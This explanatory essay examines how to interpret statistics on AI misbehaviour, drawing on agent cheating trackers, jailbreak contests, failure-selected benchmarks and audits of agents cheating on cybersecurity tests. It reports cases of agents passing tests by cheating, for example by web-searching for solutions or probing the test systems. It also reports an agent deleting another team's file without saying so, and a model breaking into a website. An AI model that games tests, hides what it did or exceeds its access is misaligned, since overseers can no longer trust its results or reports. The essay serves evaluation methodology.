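Gray Swan's tracker gives a cheating rate for each model on the same tasks, which incident lists do not. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) says the test has 25 scenarios set in 11 environments, and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using, and finished without reporting the deletion. Cheating rates range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

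A gap that wide is good evidence that the models behave differently on these tasks. The numbers are harder to apply to other work, because each is an average over scenarios that Gray Swan chose. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%. It could have cheated in 8% of runs in every scenario, or in every run of two scenarios and never in the other 23. The first pattern would suggest a general tendency, and the second a weakness that matters a great deal to anyone whose work resembles those two scenarios. An overseer should look at the results for each scenario as well as the average.

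Gray Swan also runs public contests in which people compete to break models. In November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and broke them 157,308 times, or 2.8 times per 100 messages. Attempts succeeded 0.3% of the time against GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest model to break, and 11.4% of the time against the easiest. If attempts were independent, 50 of them would have a 14% chance of breaking GPT-6.1 Terra at least once and would almost always break the easiest model.

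The attempts depend on one another and on who makes them. Only 1,179 of the contestants broke anything, and they averaged 133 breaks each, so many of the breaks probably came from repeating or adjusting something that had already worked. More skilled contestants would have broken the same models more often. The ranking of the models is probably more reliable than their break rates, provided that equally skilled people attacked each model.

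Some benchmarks use questions chosen because models have already failed them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) has 544 questions that are easy for people but that at least one model had got wrong. The five best of the 18 models tested still answered 96% to 98% of them correctly on a single try. Those five averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

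A model's score on such an exam understates how well it does on easy questions in general, and the selection can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose two models each fail 5% of easy questions. Each model fails the same questions every time, but its failures are unrelated to the other's. On an exam made only from the first model's failures, the first model would score zero and the second 95%. An overseer who uses this kind of exam to rank models needs to know which models' failures supplied the questions.

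The drop from about 97% to 86% is also partly due to the scoring rule. A model with an independent 97% chance of being right on each try would be right five times in a row only 86% of the time. Requiring every try to succeed lowers a score, just as accepting any success out of 392 raises an attack success rate. Both scores are useful, but someone who relies on a model for the same task every day will care more about the one that requires every try to succeed.

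### When somebody checks the findings

Software maintainers can usually test whether the bugs that security researchers report are real. They can use the share they confirm to judge how far to trust the next report. At curl, AI-generated submissions pushed that share below 5%, so its maintainers could expect fewer than one real vulnerability in every 20 reports.

A single accuracy rate for all reporters can hide large differences between them. If a careful team files 10 of 100 reports and half of its reports are correct, while the other 90 are all wrong, the overall rate is 5%. A maintainer who applied that rate to every reporter would underrate the careful team. Keeping a separate record for each reporter avoids this.

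A much larger share of reported bugs can be confirmed when the reporter has to demonstrate each bug first, as EVIDENT did with its test programs. But Codex achieved a similar share after dismissing nearly half of the real bugs. A high confirmation rate therefore doesn't show that a reporter finds most of the faults, because a cautious reporter can achieve one by submitting only the obvious cases.

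Audits of AI agents that cheat on tests show how much missed cases can matter. The US standards agency NIST used an automated tool to search old test records for cheating, and people confirmed every case of successful cheating that it reported. NIST warns that the tool may have missed some cases, and describes its figures as detections by the tool rather than an absolute claim about any model's behaviour. According to *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), NIST's audit found cheating in 0.3% of the records for Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. Kouremetis ran 22 newer models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, audited each run individually, and found that 37.1% of passes involved cheating when the models had no instructions against it.

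NIST's percentage is a share of all records, including failed attempts, while Kouremetis's is a share of passes. The models in the second audit passed 41.5% of the tasks, 26.1% without cheating, so they passed by cheating in 15.4% of all runs. That is about 50 times NIST's figure instead of 120 times. Another audit, which Kouremetis also cites, found cheating in 3.4% of successful runs, which can be compared directly with the 37.1%. The remaining differences could come from the models, the tasks, what the agents had access to, or how thoroughly each team looked for cheating.

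AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) reports cheating in all of the British institute's capability evaluations. This could be consistent with a cheating rate of 0.3%, because if an agent cheats in 0.3% of runs, an evaluation with 1,000 independent runs has a 95% chance of containing at least one case. The rates for particular models are more informative. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts GPT-5.4's rate on cybersecurity tasks at 14.1%.

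### When one example is enough

Many red teams would say they are trying to prove that a failure is possible, so that the developer can fix it, and aren't trying to measure anything. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this defence. They say red teaming can provide valuable examples of bad behaviour, including kinds nobody had thought to look for, but they criticise people who turn the results into rates and compare them.

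A confirmed example is enough when the overseer would make the same decision whether the failure was common or rare. After the hospital case and others, OpenAI blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation. It didn't need to know how often a model would break into a website to make that decision. A repair is worth making if it costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. If a repair costs $10,000 and the failure would do $1 million of damage, the repair is justified when the chance that the failure will ever happen is more than 1 in 100. An example is also enough when a developer has claimed that the failure can't happen, or when a rule forbids releasing any system capable of it.

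Examples of failures are not enough to choose between two systems, or to decide whether to withdraw a useful one over a failure that may be extremely rare. They also can't show that a repair worked. In Kouremetis's experiment, the strictest instructions against cheating cut the models' measured tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and in four models an instruction against cheating made it more common. The cheating also shifted from searching the web for solutions towards probing the systems that ran the test. A tester who looked only for web searches would have overestimated how well the instructions worked.

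Kaur similarly warns that a model can learn to refuse a particular wording without learning to avoid the harm behind it, and recommends that developers report how a model does against new families of attack as well as familiar ones. Efroni's tasks can be used to check whether a warning about one way of cheating also prevents others it doesn't mention. Without such tests, a developer who has fixed every example in a red team's report knows only that those examples no longer work.
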